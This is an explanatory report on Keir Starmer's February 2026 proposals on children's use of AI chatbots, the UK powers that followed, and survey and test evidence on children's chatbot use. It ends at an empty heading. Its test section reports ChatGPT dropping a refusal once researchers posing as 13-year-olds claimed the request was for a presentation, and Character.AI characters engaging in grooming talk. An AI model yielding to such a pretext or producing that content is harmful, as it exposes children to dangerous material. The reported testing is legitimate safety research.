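# Keir Starmer's February 2026 remarks on banning under-16s from AI chatbots and stopping them getting around the rules

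## What did Starmer say in February 2026, and why then?

On Monday 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, visited a community hub in Putney, south-west London, to talk to parents and teenagers about children's safety online, including with AI chatbots. An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, lets a user converse with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce human-like replies. His government promised that day to make all chatbot providers protect their users from illegal content. On children's use of chatbots it promised only to consult, leaving open whether the law should ban under-16s from chatbots altogether or allow them in under stricter controls, and how to stop children from getting around the rules.

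Starmer wanted to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online services responsible for protecting users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it. Any age limit depends on age assurance, which means establishing a user's age or age range from documents, by estimation (from a face, for instance) or by inference from how the person uses a service. Simply declaring an age does not count. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a person's traffic through another server. People use VPNs for privacy and work, but a teenager in Leeds can also use one to appear to be in another country, where British age checks do not apply. The government announced its decisions later in 2026, starting on 15 June. It chose limits on chatbots over a general ban, and it set no age limit on VPNs.

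### The visit to Putney

The hub belongs to St Mary's Church, beside the Thames, where Oliver Cromwell's army held the Putney Debates in 1647 on who should have the vote. *Prime Minister announces new online safety measures in Putney visit*, by the local MP Fleur Anderson, lists the visitors as Starmer, Anderson, the Mayor of London Sadiq Khan, the technology secretary Liz Kendall and the schools minister Georgia Gould. According to ChiswickW4's *Prime Minister Comes to Putney to Announce Online Safety Plans* (2026), Starmer met local schoolchildren, answered their questions and spoke with parents about the difficulties families face online. Neither account records what individual parents asked him.

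One teenager's question did reach the national press. The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in 'months not years' to protect children* (2026) reports that a 17-year-old asked whether giving young people the vote might be "incompatible" with an age limit on social media, since most of them get their news there. Starmer agreed that hardly any young people read newspapers or watched the evening bulletin, and said the government must not cut off their "sensible, good access" to news. Putney.news' *Were you there?* adds that he defended votes at 16 and did not explain how he would protect that access. A limit set at 16 would still let 16- and 17-year-old voters use social media, so the conflict is smaller than the question implied. However, it would affect where they learned to get news before their first election.

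The visit took place on Monday 16 February, according to ChiswickW4 and the Associated Press pool captions in BTA's *Britain Politics* (2026). The UK government's consultation paper, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), gives the same date for the announcement. Some coverage makes the visit look a day later. Stacey (2026), in *Internet safety What the PM has announced*, wrote in the Guardian of 17 February that the prime minister had made his announcement "yesterday", and Putney.news also placed the visit "yesterday".

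### Press release, remarks and interviews

Much of what newspapers printed as Starmer's announcement came from a UK government press release published on Sunday 15 February, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*. Its one firm commitment on chatbots was that ministers would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, so that they could require chatbots outside the Online Safety Act to protect users of all ages from illegal content. The plans for children were much less definite. The coming consultation would include "examining restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots" and options to "age restrict or limit children's VPN use" where it undermined safety protections. The government specified no age for either idea and did not mention banning chatbots.

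Starmer's spoken remarks the next day had less detail. CNN's Ziady, in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*, quoted him telling the Putney audience that the law has trouble keeping up with fast-moving technology, and that "for AI chatbots we need to take the necessary measures". The quotations are reporters' transcriptions, and DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) has "AI bots" in the same sentence. He also described the government's January dispute with Elon Musk over the chatbot Grok as a battle won, and said ministers would have to do the same with all AI bots. These remarks left unclear whether a 14-year-old would still be able to use ChatGPT.

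The reports of Starmer's visit do not quote him proposing to ban children from chatbots, even as a possibility. The closest he came was a remark about social media. In *Social media ban for under 16s 'within months', Starmer says*, McShane reported for the radio station LBC that Starmer complained the Online Safety Act had taken eight years from idea to outcome. Starmer said the country could not wait that long again to settle "whether we ban it or [put] massive restrictions in place", where "it" meant social media. The same choice arose for chatbots because the government put both subjects into one consultation.

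Children can get around an age limit with a false birthdate, someone else's account, a VPN or some other method. Starmer addressed this most clearly in *Giving children the space to grow*, a post to his newsletter subscribers. He promised parents that he would "stop kids getting around age limits", and the only method he named was "limiting VPN access for kids", which he listed among the things that new powers might allow.

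In interviews that morning, Kendall came closer than Starmer to explaining why chatbots might be a problem for children in particular. Reuters' *UK eyes rapid ban on social media for under 16s* (2026) reports her saying that some children were becoming personally attached to chatbots whose developers had not planned for children's safety. That is a worry about companionship and dependence, which a duty to remove illegal material would do little to address. She told Times Radio, as The Independent reported, that the planned change on illegal content was "for anyone, adults too". She also suggested a regular online safety bill, modelled on the Finance Bill that follows each budget, so that Parliament could revise the rules as technology changed. Proposals on children would come before the summer.

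News reports often ran these statements together. DW presented a sentence from the press release, about forcing all chatbot providers to obey the illegal content duties, as Starmer's own words. Putney.news reported that he had confirmed a social media ban for under-16s "within months", and LBC's headline gave much the same impression. He had promised to act within months on the consultation's findings, whatever they were. Stacey accurately reported in the Guardian that Starmer had "not yet given his full backing" even to the social media ban, which was by far the more developed of the two ideas.

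### Why February?

The immediate prompt for Starmer's remarks was Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X. Around the turn of the year, users were getting it to produce sexualised pictures of real people. A University of Oxford commentary traces the public outcry to sexualised images of minors, a picture of the Princess of Wales in a bikini, and then images of women circulating widely on X. Ofcom urgently contacted Musk's side. On 3 January Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X issued a similar warning the next day. Starmer was not satisfied with a policy that blamed users. Sky News' *Starmer threatens to 'control' Grok* (2026) describes the escalation that followed, including a formal Ofcom investigation into whether X had failed in its duties under the Online Safety Act. X then restricted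 the function.

Starmer got little from this at home. In *Starmer's war with Big Tech*, published in the New Statesman on the day of the Putney visit, Eaton (2026) argued that Musk had "blinked first" but that an internal Labour row had overshadowed the victory. Eaton saw a social media ban as a chance for the prime minister to unite his party and the country. On that reading, the February announcement was partly an attempt to win the credit Starmer had not received in January. His mentions of Grok in the press release, in his newsletter and in Putney fit that reading.

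The Grok affair, though, was an awkward argument for new law on children and chatbots. Ofcom could investigate X under the existing Act because X's users see one another's posts. The Act did not cover chatbots that, in Ofcom's words quoted by DW, "only allow people to interact with the chatbot itself". The scandal was also about the people in the pictures, some of them children, and hardly about children who talk to chatbots. It showed that a chatbot could do serious harm and that a government could make its owner back down, but it had little bearing on whether under-16s should be allowed to use one.

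The pressure over social media had a different source and was more urgent. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, and by mid-January British ministers were openly discussing doing the same. On 15 January the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said Starmer was encouraging the debate, according to Bloomberg's *UK Weighs Australia-Style Social Media Ban for Children* (2026). A cross-party group then brought an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to keep children off social media. The House of Lords had voted for a policy similar to Australia's by 23 January, when Livingstone (2026), in *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban for children*, asked for more evidence and for children themselves to be heard.

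That vote gave Starmer a timing problem, because the amendment would return to the House of Commons, where his own MPs would have to vote on it. The House magazine's *Inside The Battle Over Banning Under-16s From Social Media* describes him as caught between a "groundswell" for a ban and child safety charities that thought a ban would do harm, while he competed with the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, to be the champion of online safety. The February plan let him promise action without saying in advance what it would be. The government would put broad powers into the same bill, consult for three months and then act in "months, not years".

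Starmer's opponents accused him of using the consultation to delay. In Nation.Cymru's *No online platform gets 'free pass' when it comes to child safety* (2026), Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister who had campaigned in the Lords for tighter controls, called it "delay dressed up as process". Munira Wilson, the Liberal Democrat education spokeswoman, said the prime minister was trying to buy time with his MPs. Becky Foljambe, founder of the campaign group Health Professionals for Safer Screens, told ministers to "stop talking and act", according to Sky News' *'No platform gets a free pass,' says PM* (2026). Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, took the other side, saying in the government's press release that enforcing age limits properly and ending addictive design would protect children far better than a blanket ban.

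The charge of delay is fair on social media, because Starmer made no decision about it in February. It is weaker on illegal content from chatbots, because the government named the bill it would amend. The delay lasted only until 15 June, when Starmer and Kendall announced plans for a social media ban for under-16s and a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots (University of Oxford, *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children*, 2026). A week later, Starmer announced his resignation (Law, *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea*, 2026).

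### From remarks to consultation questions

Reuters and CNN both reported on 16 February that a consultation on the social media ban was already under way, but the questionnaire opened on 2 March 2026, to run for three months. Ministers launched it with a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which listed the decisions that responses would help shape, including "whether children should be able to use AI chatbots without restriction". VPNs are not on that list, but the statement later mentions them among the things the new powers would let ministers regulate.

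The full consultation paper takes chatbots at the end of its second chapter, on possible interventions, and age checks and circumvention in its third, on enforcement. These are the questions that bear most directly on what Starmer had raised:

| No. | Question | How people could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | "What are the benefits to children of using AI chatbots?" | In their own words |
| 27 | "Which AI chatbot features are most risky for children?" | Any number of items from a list |
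| 28 | "Which functionalities of AI chatbots should minimum age restrictions apply to?" | In their own words |
| 29 | "Should AI chatbots have minimum age restrictions?" | Minimum age; limits on features; both; no; don't know |
| 31 | Whether "adults should complete age checks more often" if that made children safer | Scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree |
| 34 | "How, if at all, could age assurance be made more effective?" | In their own words |
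| 37 | What government should "prioritise to reduce circumvention of online safety rules" | More education for children; restricting their access to VPNs; neither; something else; don't know |
| 38 | Whether "everyone should go through age checks to access a VPN" if that kept children off them | Scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree |
| 40 | "What should be considered to make age-restricting VPNs effective and workable?" | In their own words |

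In question 29, the government formally offered a choice between a ban and something less, but its version differed in two ways from how politicians and reporters had discussed that choice. First, the government asked people to pick an age limit of 13, 14, 15 or 16 for social media but offered no ages for chatbots, so a person who ticked "minimum age requirements" might have had a limit of 13 in mind, or 18. Second, the alternative it offered was to restrict features and functionalities, while the public argument had mostly been about content. The government explained in the paper that some of the risks come from how a chatbot behaves, with emotional dependence as the main example. The list under question 27 therefore includes the imitation of friendship, romance and empathy, flattering language, memory of earlier conversations, and sexual or romantic role-play, alongside false answers and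 the type of content a chatbot generates.

The questions on age checks cover drawbacks as well as effectiveness. A service can only keep children out by finding out which users are adults, and question 31 is addressed directly to adults about that burden. Question 33 covers the effects of wider age checks on privacy and business, and question 35 covers how to judge whether the technology works.

The government acknowledged that no regulation "will stop a sibling sharing a device", and it promised that no parent or child would face a fine or other punishment if children got past the safeguards. Question 36 covers the methods children use besides VPNs. Question 37 lists only two specific remedies, education and VPN restrictions, so respondents who wanted platforms to do more to detect evasion had to write that in under "other". Question 38 is harder to interpret because respondents must assume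 that age checks would keep children off VPNs, and someone who thinks they would not could still agree with it.

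## Which chatbots did the law cover, and what powers did ministers take?

When Starmer spoke in Putney, the Online Safety Act already covered many AI chatbots. Coverage depended on features such as web search, which have little to do with how safe a chatbot is for a child. Two Acts that became law on 29 April 2026 gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to the other chatbots, and to restrict children's access to any chatbot. Ministers use both powers by making regulations, which are detailed rules made under an Act of Parliament. Until they do, the new Acts bring no more chatbots under the Online Safety Act and set no age limit for using one.

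### Three kinds of regulated service

The Online Safety Act has no category of its own for chatbots. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot comes under the Act only if it is, or is part of, one of three kinds of service:

- A user-to-user service lets people share messages, images, videos or other data with other people, as a social network does.
- A search service lets people search more than one website or database.
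- A pornography service publishes pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot.

Four examples show how these tests work in practice.

| Chatbot | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, as built into X | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | X's users see one another's posts, including pictures made with Grok |
| A chatbot that looks up live web pages before it answers | Yes, as a search service | It searches many websites |
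| A site where users design characters and publish them for others to talk to | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Each character is something one user shares with others |
| A private companion app that answers only from its own language model | No | The user meets nobody else, the app searches nothing, and it cannot produce pornography |

The Act covered Grok only in part. Ofcom treats an AI-generated picture posted on a social network as user-generated content, just like a photograph, so X was responsible for Grok's pictures once they were on its network. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). According to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, it could not investigate xAI, the company that provides Grok.

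A service in the pornography category must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from the pornography, but this duty does not cover anything else a chatbot might tell a child. Under Ofcom's standard, the age checks must be accurate, robust, reliable and fair. The duty is in section 81 of the Act and has applied since 17 January 2025, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026).

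Search causes the most confusion about which chatbots the Act covers. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explains to Parliament why ministers want a power, distinguishes chatbots that search the live internet from those that "only draw responses from their underlying model". But one product can search the web for one answer and rely on its model for the next. A peer complained in the House of Lords that some companies called generative AI a search service, and so fully within the Act, while others argued the opposite (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The government conceded in its memorandum that some chatbots remained unregulated because of "certain technicalities of the way that the service operates", and a child using two similar chatbots would have no way of knowing which one the law covered.

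### Illegal content and harmful content

Services covered by the Act also have two sets of duties, which Woodhouse (2026) describes in *The Online Safety Act*, written for the House of Commons Library. Since March 2025, every user-to-user and search service has had to reduce the risk of people using it for crime and remove illegal content. For "priority offences", including terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children, companies must act proactively. These illegal content duties protect users of all ages.

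The other set of duties protects only under-18s and applies to services that children are likely to use. Those services must keep children away from some material that adults may lawfully see. Woodhouse's examples are content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, content that depicts or encourages serious violence, and bullying. These duties took full effect on 25 July 2025.

Chatbots that count as user-to-user or search services therefore already had to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Kanishka Narayan, then the online safety minister, confirmed in a written answer of 5 June 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), that the Act placed these duties on "some AI chatbots". For the remaining chatbots, Starmer had promised only the illegal content duties.

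Suppose a 13-year-old asks a chatbot to help her hide an eating disorder from her parents. The provider already has a duty to protect her from answers that encourage the disorder if the chatbot searches the web, but not if it is a private companion app. Extending the illegal content duties would not close this gap, because the answer is probably legal. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (Stephenson Harwood, 2026) called the gap a serious risk, particularly for children, and gave the example of chatbot output that encourages people to harm or kill themselves.

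A person in England who deliberately encourages someone's suicide commits a crime, but when the encouragement comes from a chatbot, there may be no such person. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, told the Lords on 18 March 2026 that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue, and that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Parents also worry about things other than harmful content. For example, a companion chatbot that tells a lonely child every night that it loves her might never produce anything illegal or on the list of harmful material.

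### The power over illegal content

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which allows the technology secretary to amend "any provision" of that Act to reduce the risks to people in the United Kingdom from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences.

The definition of an AI service covers any internet service that can generate content with AI, however small a part of the service that is. It includes companion apps and even photo editors with one AI feature. Ministers can narrow the definition by exempting some kinds of service or by setting thresholds, such as a minimum size. A language model that a teenager downloads and runs offline is not an internet service, so on the plain wording it falls outside ministers' power.

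Ministers could use section 216A to:

- give AI services the same duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines, or similar ones
- make providers report AI-generated material showing the sexual exploitation or abuse of children
- let Ofcom demand information from providers, charge them fees and fine them
- extend to all illegal AI-generated content some duties that, for other services, cover only priority offences.

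The government said in its memorandum that chatbots work differently enough from social networks and search engines to need "more tailored duties". Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons agreed that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, but warned that these would further complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive.

Ministers cannot use section 216A to control legal but harmful answers. Every duty they impose must be intended to reduce the risks from illegal AI content or criminal use of AI. They also may not change the Act's definition of harm. Kidron told the Lords that the "very broad power" was "not matched by substance". She objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content.

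The amendment only allowed ministers to impose duties on chatbots later, though ministers sometimes spoke as if those duties already applied. On 14 April the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told MPs that, under the amendment, chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images or face enforcement by Ofcom (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes the position more accurately: the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots.

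Other parts of the same Act deal with AI more directly. They make it a crime for individuals or companies to make or supply AI tools for generating sexual images of children, or "nudification" tools that produce fake intimate images of real people. User-to-user and search services will also have to act within 48 hours when someone reports an intimate image shared without consent. These measures address the Grok scandal more closely than section 216A does, but they have little to do with ordinary conversations between children and chatbots.

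On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system, and MPs rejected the Lords' plan on 14 April, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. A criminal offence would have been in the Act itself, without waiting for a minister to make regulations. But prosecutors would have had to prove a case against each developer in court, whereas a regulator can demand changes before anyone is hurt.

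### The power over children's access

Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 is more relevant to Starmer's question about under-16s. It adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, letting ministers require providers of specified internet services to "prevent" or "restrict" access by children up to an age the ministers choose. The rules can cover a whole service or particular features, and ministers can set a different age for each kind of rule. The harm they are guarding against need not involve anything illegal.

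This wording could support an outright ban on chatbots for under-16s. A chatbot on the web or in an app is an internet service, and ministers may specify services by description, so they would not have to name each chatbot. The section refers to children "of, or under" a specified age, so such a ban would set the age at 15. Its purpose would have to be to protect children from a risk of harm, and ministers would have to take account of how children use the service and how its effects vary with age. They would also have to consider the responses to the consultation. These conditions do not rule out a ban, but they might make a badly argued one easier to challenge in court.

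The wording equally allows limits on features. The section's examples include daily time limits, restrictions on the hours of use and restrictions on contact from strangers. The mandatory breaks for under-18s that the government announced in July 2026, reported in MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026), are similar to daily time limits.

As drafted, section 214A gives ministers a clearer basis for banning under-16s from chatbots than for controlling what chatbots say to them. It covers access to services and features, and sexual role-play is plausibly a feature. But a rule that a chatbot must not praise fasting to a 13-year-old would apply to ordinary conversation, where there is no separate feature to switch off. Ministers might still be able to control content indirectly. The section lets them make exceptions and refer to published standards, so they could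 bar under-16s from all chatbots except those that meet a standard for safe content. They could also try to apply the Act's existing duties on harmful content to more chatbots, since regulations may apply "any provision" of the Act with modifications. No court has tested either approach.

Ministers also gained a way to give parents a say over some chatbots without banning any. From the age of 13, children in the UK can consent to an online company's use of their personal data without a parent's agreement. Section 72 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers raise that age to as high as 16, either generally or for particular services. If they raised it to 16 for chatbots, a company that relied on consent to process a 14-year-old's data would need a parent's agreement.

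### Has either power been used?

Ministers appear not to have laid draft regulations before Parliament under either section by early December 2026. On 16 November Ian Murray, by then the minister for online safety, still described the Online Safety Act in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) as placing duties on "regulated user-to-user and search services". He was presenting stronger measures against illegal content on services that the Act already covered.

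The two powers have different deadlines. Ministers do not have to use section 216A. The technology secretary must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026 under section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act, unless draft regulations come first. There is no deadline for the regulations themselves, and a minister could meet the reporting duty by saying that very little progress had been made.

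Parliament went further on children's access, saying the technology secretary "must" make whatever regulations he or she considers appropriate after the consultation. Section 71 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act also required a progress statement within three months of the Act becoming law, with a timetable for putting the first draft regulations before Parliament within another 12 months. If ministers miss that date, they must explain why and then produce the draft within six months of the explanation.

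The UK government set itself a faster schedule. Its *Fact sheet* (2026) of 15 June promised the first regulations before the end of the year, with changes taking effect in spring 2027. It covered social media, livestreaming and contact from strangers, but did not mention chatbots. Ministers could therefore meet the legal deadline with regulations on social media alone and leave chatbots for later.

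### Fines, blocking and companies abroad

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the Online Safety Act up to 10% of its global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood. It can also ask a court to order other businesses to withdraw their services from the company or block access to it. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom has already fined platforms for failing to protect users from illegal content and pornography. By March 2026 it had opened investigations into companies responsible for more than 90 services, according to the UK government's consultation paper.

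Ministers can use the new power in section 216A to make regulations giving Ofcom the same enforcement powers over AI services, including fines. Under the new power in section 214A, they can make a rule on children's access enforceable in the same way as the Act's existing duties. A chatbot provider that ignored an age limit could then face the same penalties as a social network that failed to remove terrorist material.

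Many chatbot providers are based outside the UK, but ministers can apply the illegal content duties to a foreign service if it has links with the UK. According to the government's memorandum, it is enough that people in the UK can use the service and that there are reasonable grounds to think it poses "a material risk of significant harm" to them. A small companion app run from abroad could meet that test without having an office or advertising in Britain.

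Making such a company obey is harder. OpenAI and Google have staff, customers and revenue in Britain, so they have strong reasons to comply with Ofcom. A small developer with no presence in the country can ignore a fine, and Ofcom may have no practical way to collect it. A court can order other businesses, such as internet access providers, to block a chatbot without the developer's cooperation, but a child with a VPN may get past the block. New apps can also appear faster than Ofcom can investigate existing ones. The penalties are therefore likely to be less effective against obscure chatbots, which may have the weakest protections, than against large, well-known ones.

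### The dispute over ministers' powers

Critics objected to how much the two Acts left for ministers to decide. The government acknowledged in its memorandum that section 216A was what lawyers call a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations. One critic told Tech Policy Press, in *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, that the problem was using such wide-ranging powers for the purpose.

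The children's access power also drew a complaint about its timing. The Lords had wanted the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to ban providing VPNs to children and to require age checks to keep under-16s off social media. MPs rejected both measures on 9 March 2026, and the government substituted what DLA Piper (2026) called an "open-ended power". By then the bill was in ping-pong, the final stage, when the two Houses send amendments back and forth until they agree. The campaign group Rights for Children protested in *Last-Minute Powers* that Parliament does not scrutinise amendments at that stage in the same way. In *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety*, the law firm Reed Smith warned companies that ministers could now impose "far-reaching requirements" without a new Act.

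The government defended the powers mainly as a way to act quickly. Its consultation page says they would let it act on the findings "without waiting for new primary legislation", meaning another Act. In its memorandum, the government said it could not write detailed duties for chatbots into the bill because it had not yet gathered evidence on which measures would work. It called the illegal content power "appropriately constrained and predictable" because ministers could use it only against illegal content and crime, and mostly to impose duties that other services already had.

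That defence is reasonable for section 216A. The section lets ministers rewrite much of the Online Safety Act, but only for a narrow purpose, and few people would argue that a chatbot should be free to produce child abuse images because it does not search the web. The case for haste is weaker now that seven months have passed without draft regulations. The government also justified the power by promising to consult before using it, but section 216A does not require ministers to consult.

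That defence does not apply to section 214A, under which ministers could bar children from an entire kind of otherwise legal service. Critics did win some concessions on this section. The version of the clause that Rights for Children printed during ping-pong began by letting ministers restrict children's access without stating a purpose, while the final Act lets them do so only to protect children from a risk of harm. DLA Piper described the result as a compromise, with a clearer commitment to act and more procedural safeguards.

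Under both sections, the House of Commons and the House of Lords must still each approve a draft of the ministers' regulations before they become law. Neither House can amend the draft, so if ministers put mandatory breaks and an age limit for chatbots into the same regulations, an MP who supported only the breaks would have to accept both or reject both.

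## How do children use chatbots, and what harms and benefits have been shown?

Most children in the UK now use AI chatbots, mainly to look things up and do schoolwork, and a small minority use them for company. Adults posing as children have got chatbots to give dangerous answers. Classroom trials have found that a chatbot can help pupils learn or hold them back, depending on its design. There is much less evidence on how often ordinary use harms or helps children, especially those under 16.

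### How many children use chatbots, and what for

The latest UK figures come from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) by Children of the Digital Age, an online safety education group in Ireland. Ofcom also surveyed 2,081 adults in Great Britain, and 64% had recently used a chatbot, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (25 November 2026).

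Among the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day and 82% every week. Children could give more than one reason for using them: 54% asked questions and explored their interests, 53% did schoolwork or homework, and only 9% wanted company or someone to talk to. Among all children online, about 28% used a chatbot daily, 43% used one for schoolwork and 7% used one for company. That last group was roughly 145 children in Ofcom's sample, too few to compare one year of age with another.

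Ofcom's earlier report *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, gives a similar figure for children using AI for company. Of the children who had used AI, 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", which is about 6% of all children aged 8 to 17. Ofcom's short summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives the 11% as a share of all children, which is almost twice the correct figure.

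The company figure probably misses some personal conversations. A girl who asks a chatbot why her friend has stopped speaking to her may think of that as getting advice. In July 2025, *Me, Myself and AI research*, from the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, found that almost a quarter of child users had asked chatbots for advice, on anything from what to wear to how to start a conversation with a friend. Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom in 2026 that they had role-played with a chatbot, for instance by asking it to behave like a person. Role-play is an even broader category than advice, and could include a pretend romance or practising for a French exam by ordering lunch from a pretend waiter.

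### Use by children under 16

Starmer's question was about under-16s, but Ofcom's headline figure of 81% combines 8-year-olds with 17-year-olds. Reports also differ on the ages it covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the range as 11 to 17, while the other two accounts give it as 8 to 17.

Other surveys give a better idea of how use changes with age. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reported a poll of 2,087 teenagers by the research company Survation. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) gives the results of a survey of primary and secondary school pupils by the Irish charity CyberSafeKids. In the United States, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) drew on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to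 17.

| Survey | Children | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026 | UK, 8 to 17, online | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% |
| Ofcom, May 2026 | UK, 8 to 17 | Had used AI for at least one activity | 56% |
| Ofcom, May 2026 | UK, 16 to 17 | Had used AI for at least one activity | 66% |
| Survation, October 2026 | UK teenagers | Currently use generative AI | 60% |
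| CyberSafeKids, September 2026 | Ireland, 8 to 12, primary school | Used AI chatbots | 55% |
| CyberSafeKids, September 2026 | Ireland, 12 to 15, secondary school | Used AI chatbots | 76% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | US, aged 9 | Had used a chatbot or companion | 36% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | US, aged 11 | Had used a chatbot or companion | 55% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | US, aged 13 | Had used a chatbot or companion | 73% |

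The surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 56% to 81% between Ofcom's two publications does not measure six months of growth. The Irish and American figures suggest that use is common well before 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots, and that a ban on under-16s would take chatbots away from most of the older children it covered. Most of those children would lose a study aid, as Survation found that 51% of UK teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023.

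In the 2025 Internet Matters survey, reported in Windows Report's *Kids Are Using AI Chatbots for More Than Homework*, 71% of vulnerable children used chatbots, compared with 62% of others. Internet Matters counted children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a health condition that needed professional help. Vulnerable children were nearly three times as likely as others to use companion chatbots such as Replika or Character.AI, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or character. General assistants were still the most popular, with ChatGPT at 43% and Google's Gemini at 32%.

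### What chatbots say to people posing as children

Surveys record what children remember doing, but few record what the chatbot answered. *Children of the Digital Age* notes that even researchers who studied young people's real conversations could examine only what the young people typed, not the replies. Other researchers and campaigners have therefore posed as children and saved the chatbots' answers.

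For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders, and drink and drugs. Sometimes ChatGPT refused at first but answered once the researcher said the information was for a presentation. The group then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly to OpenAI's model through its developer interface, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. Because the researchers chose prompts on dangerous subjects, the 53% does not measure how often ChatGPT gave children harmful answers in ordinary use. OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 models.

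A companion chatbot did worse in another 2025 test. Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults talk to characters on Character.AI through accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation they recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. At the time, a 14-year-old would have had little trouble reaching those characters. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, so the test no longer reflects what the company offers children.

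In a more recent test, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. It assessed whether each of the 1,800 responses challenged, reinforced or intensified the harmful belief. About one in thirty responses from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, according to Children of the Digital Age. The one fringe chatbot generally did worse. Among the mainstream systems, companion chatbots were riskier than general assistants.

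At ten responses per conversation, a rate of one in thirty averages out at one high-risk response in every three conversations, although these may have been concentrated in a few. Mainstream chatbots became more likely to give a harmful response as a conversation went on, which a safety test that asks a single bad question and checks for a refusal would miss. Most of the harmful responses supported conspiracy theories and did not encourage violence. The institute did not observe any children, and a child who brings up such subjects with a chatbot may do so once, out of curiosity.

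Children could be easier for chatbots to mislead than adults. Ofcom's May research found that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person, while 43% would trust it less. About one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 already rely on chatbots for news, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *Children of the Digital Age*. Experiments have measured how chatbots influence what people do, but only in adults. *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) tested 14,779 UK adults, who talked to an AI for about seven minutes before deciding whether to sign real petitions or give to charity. The effects on a 12-year-old could be larger or smaller.

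Regulators have taken the danger of chatbots to children seriously, but they don't know how common the harm is. In September 2025 Australia's online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations were a "clear and present danger" to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Are 'Clear Danger' to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025). Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on chatbots, and said Ofcom would also use fictional accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds to regularly check social media and video services.

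### Emotional dependence

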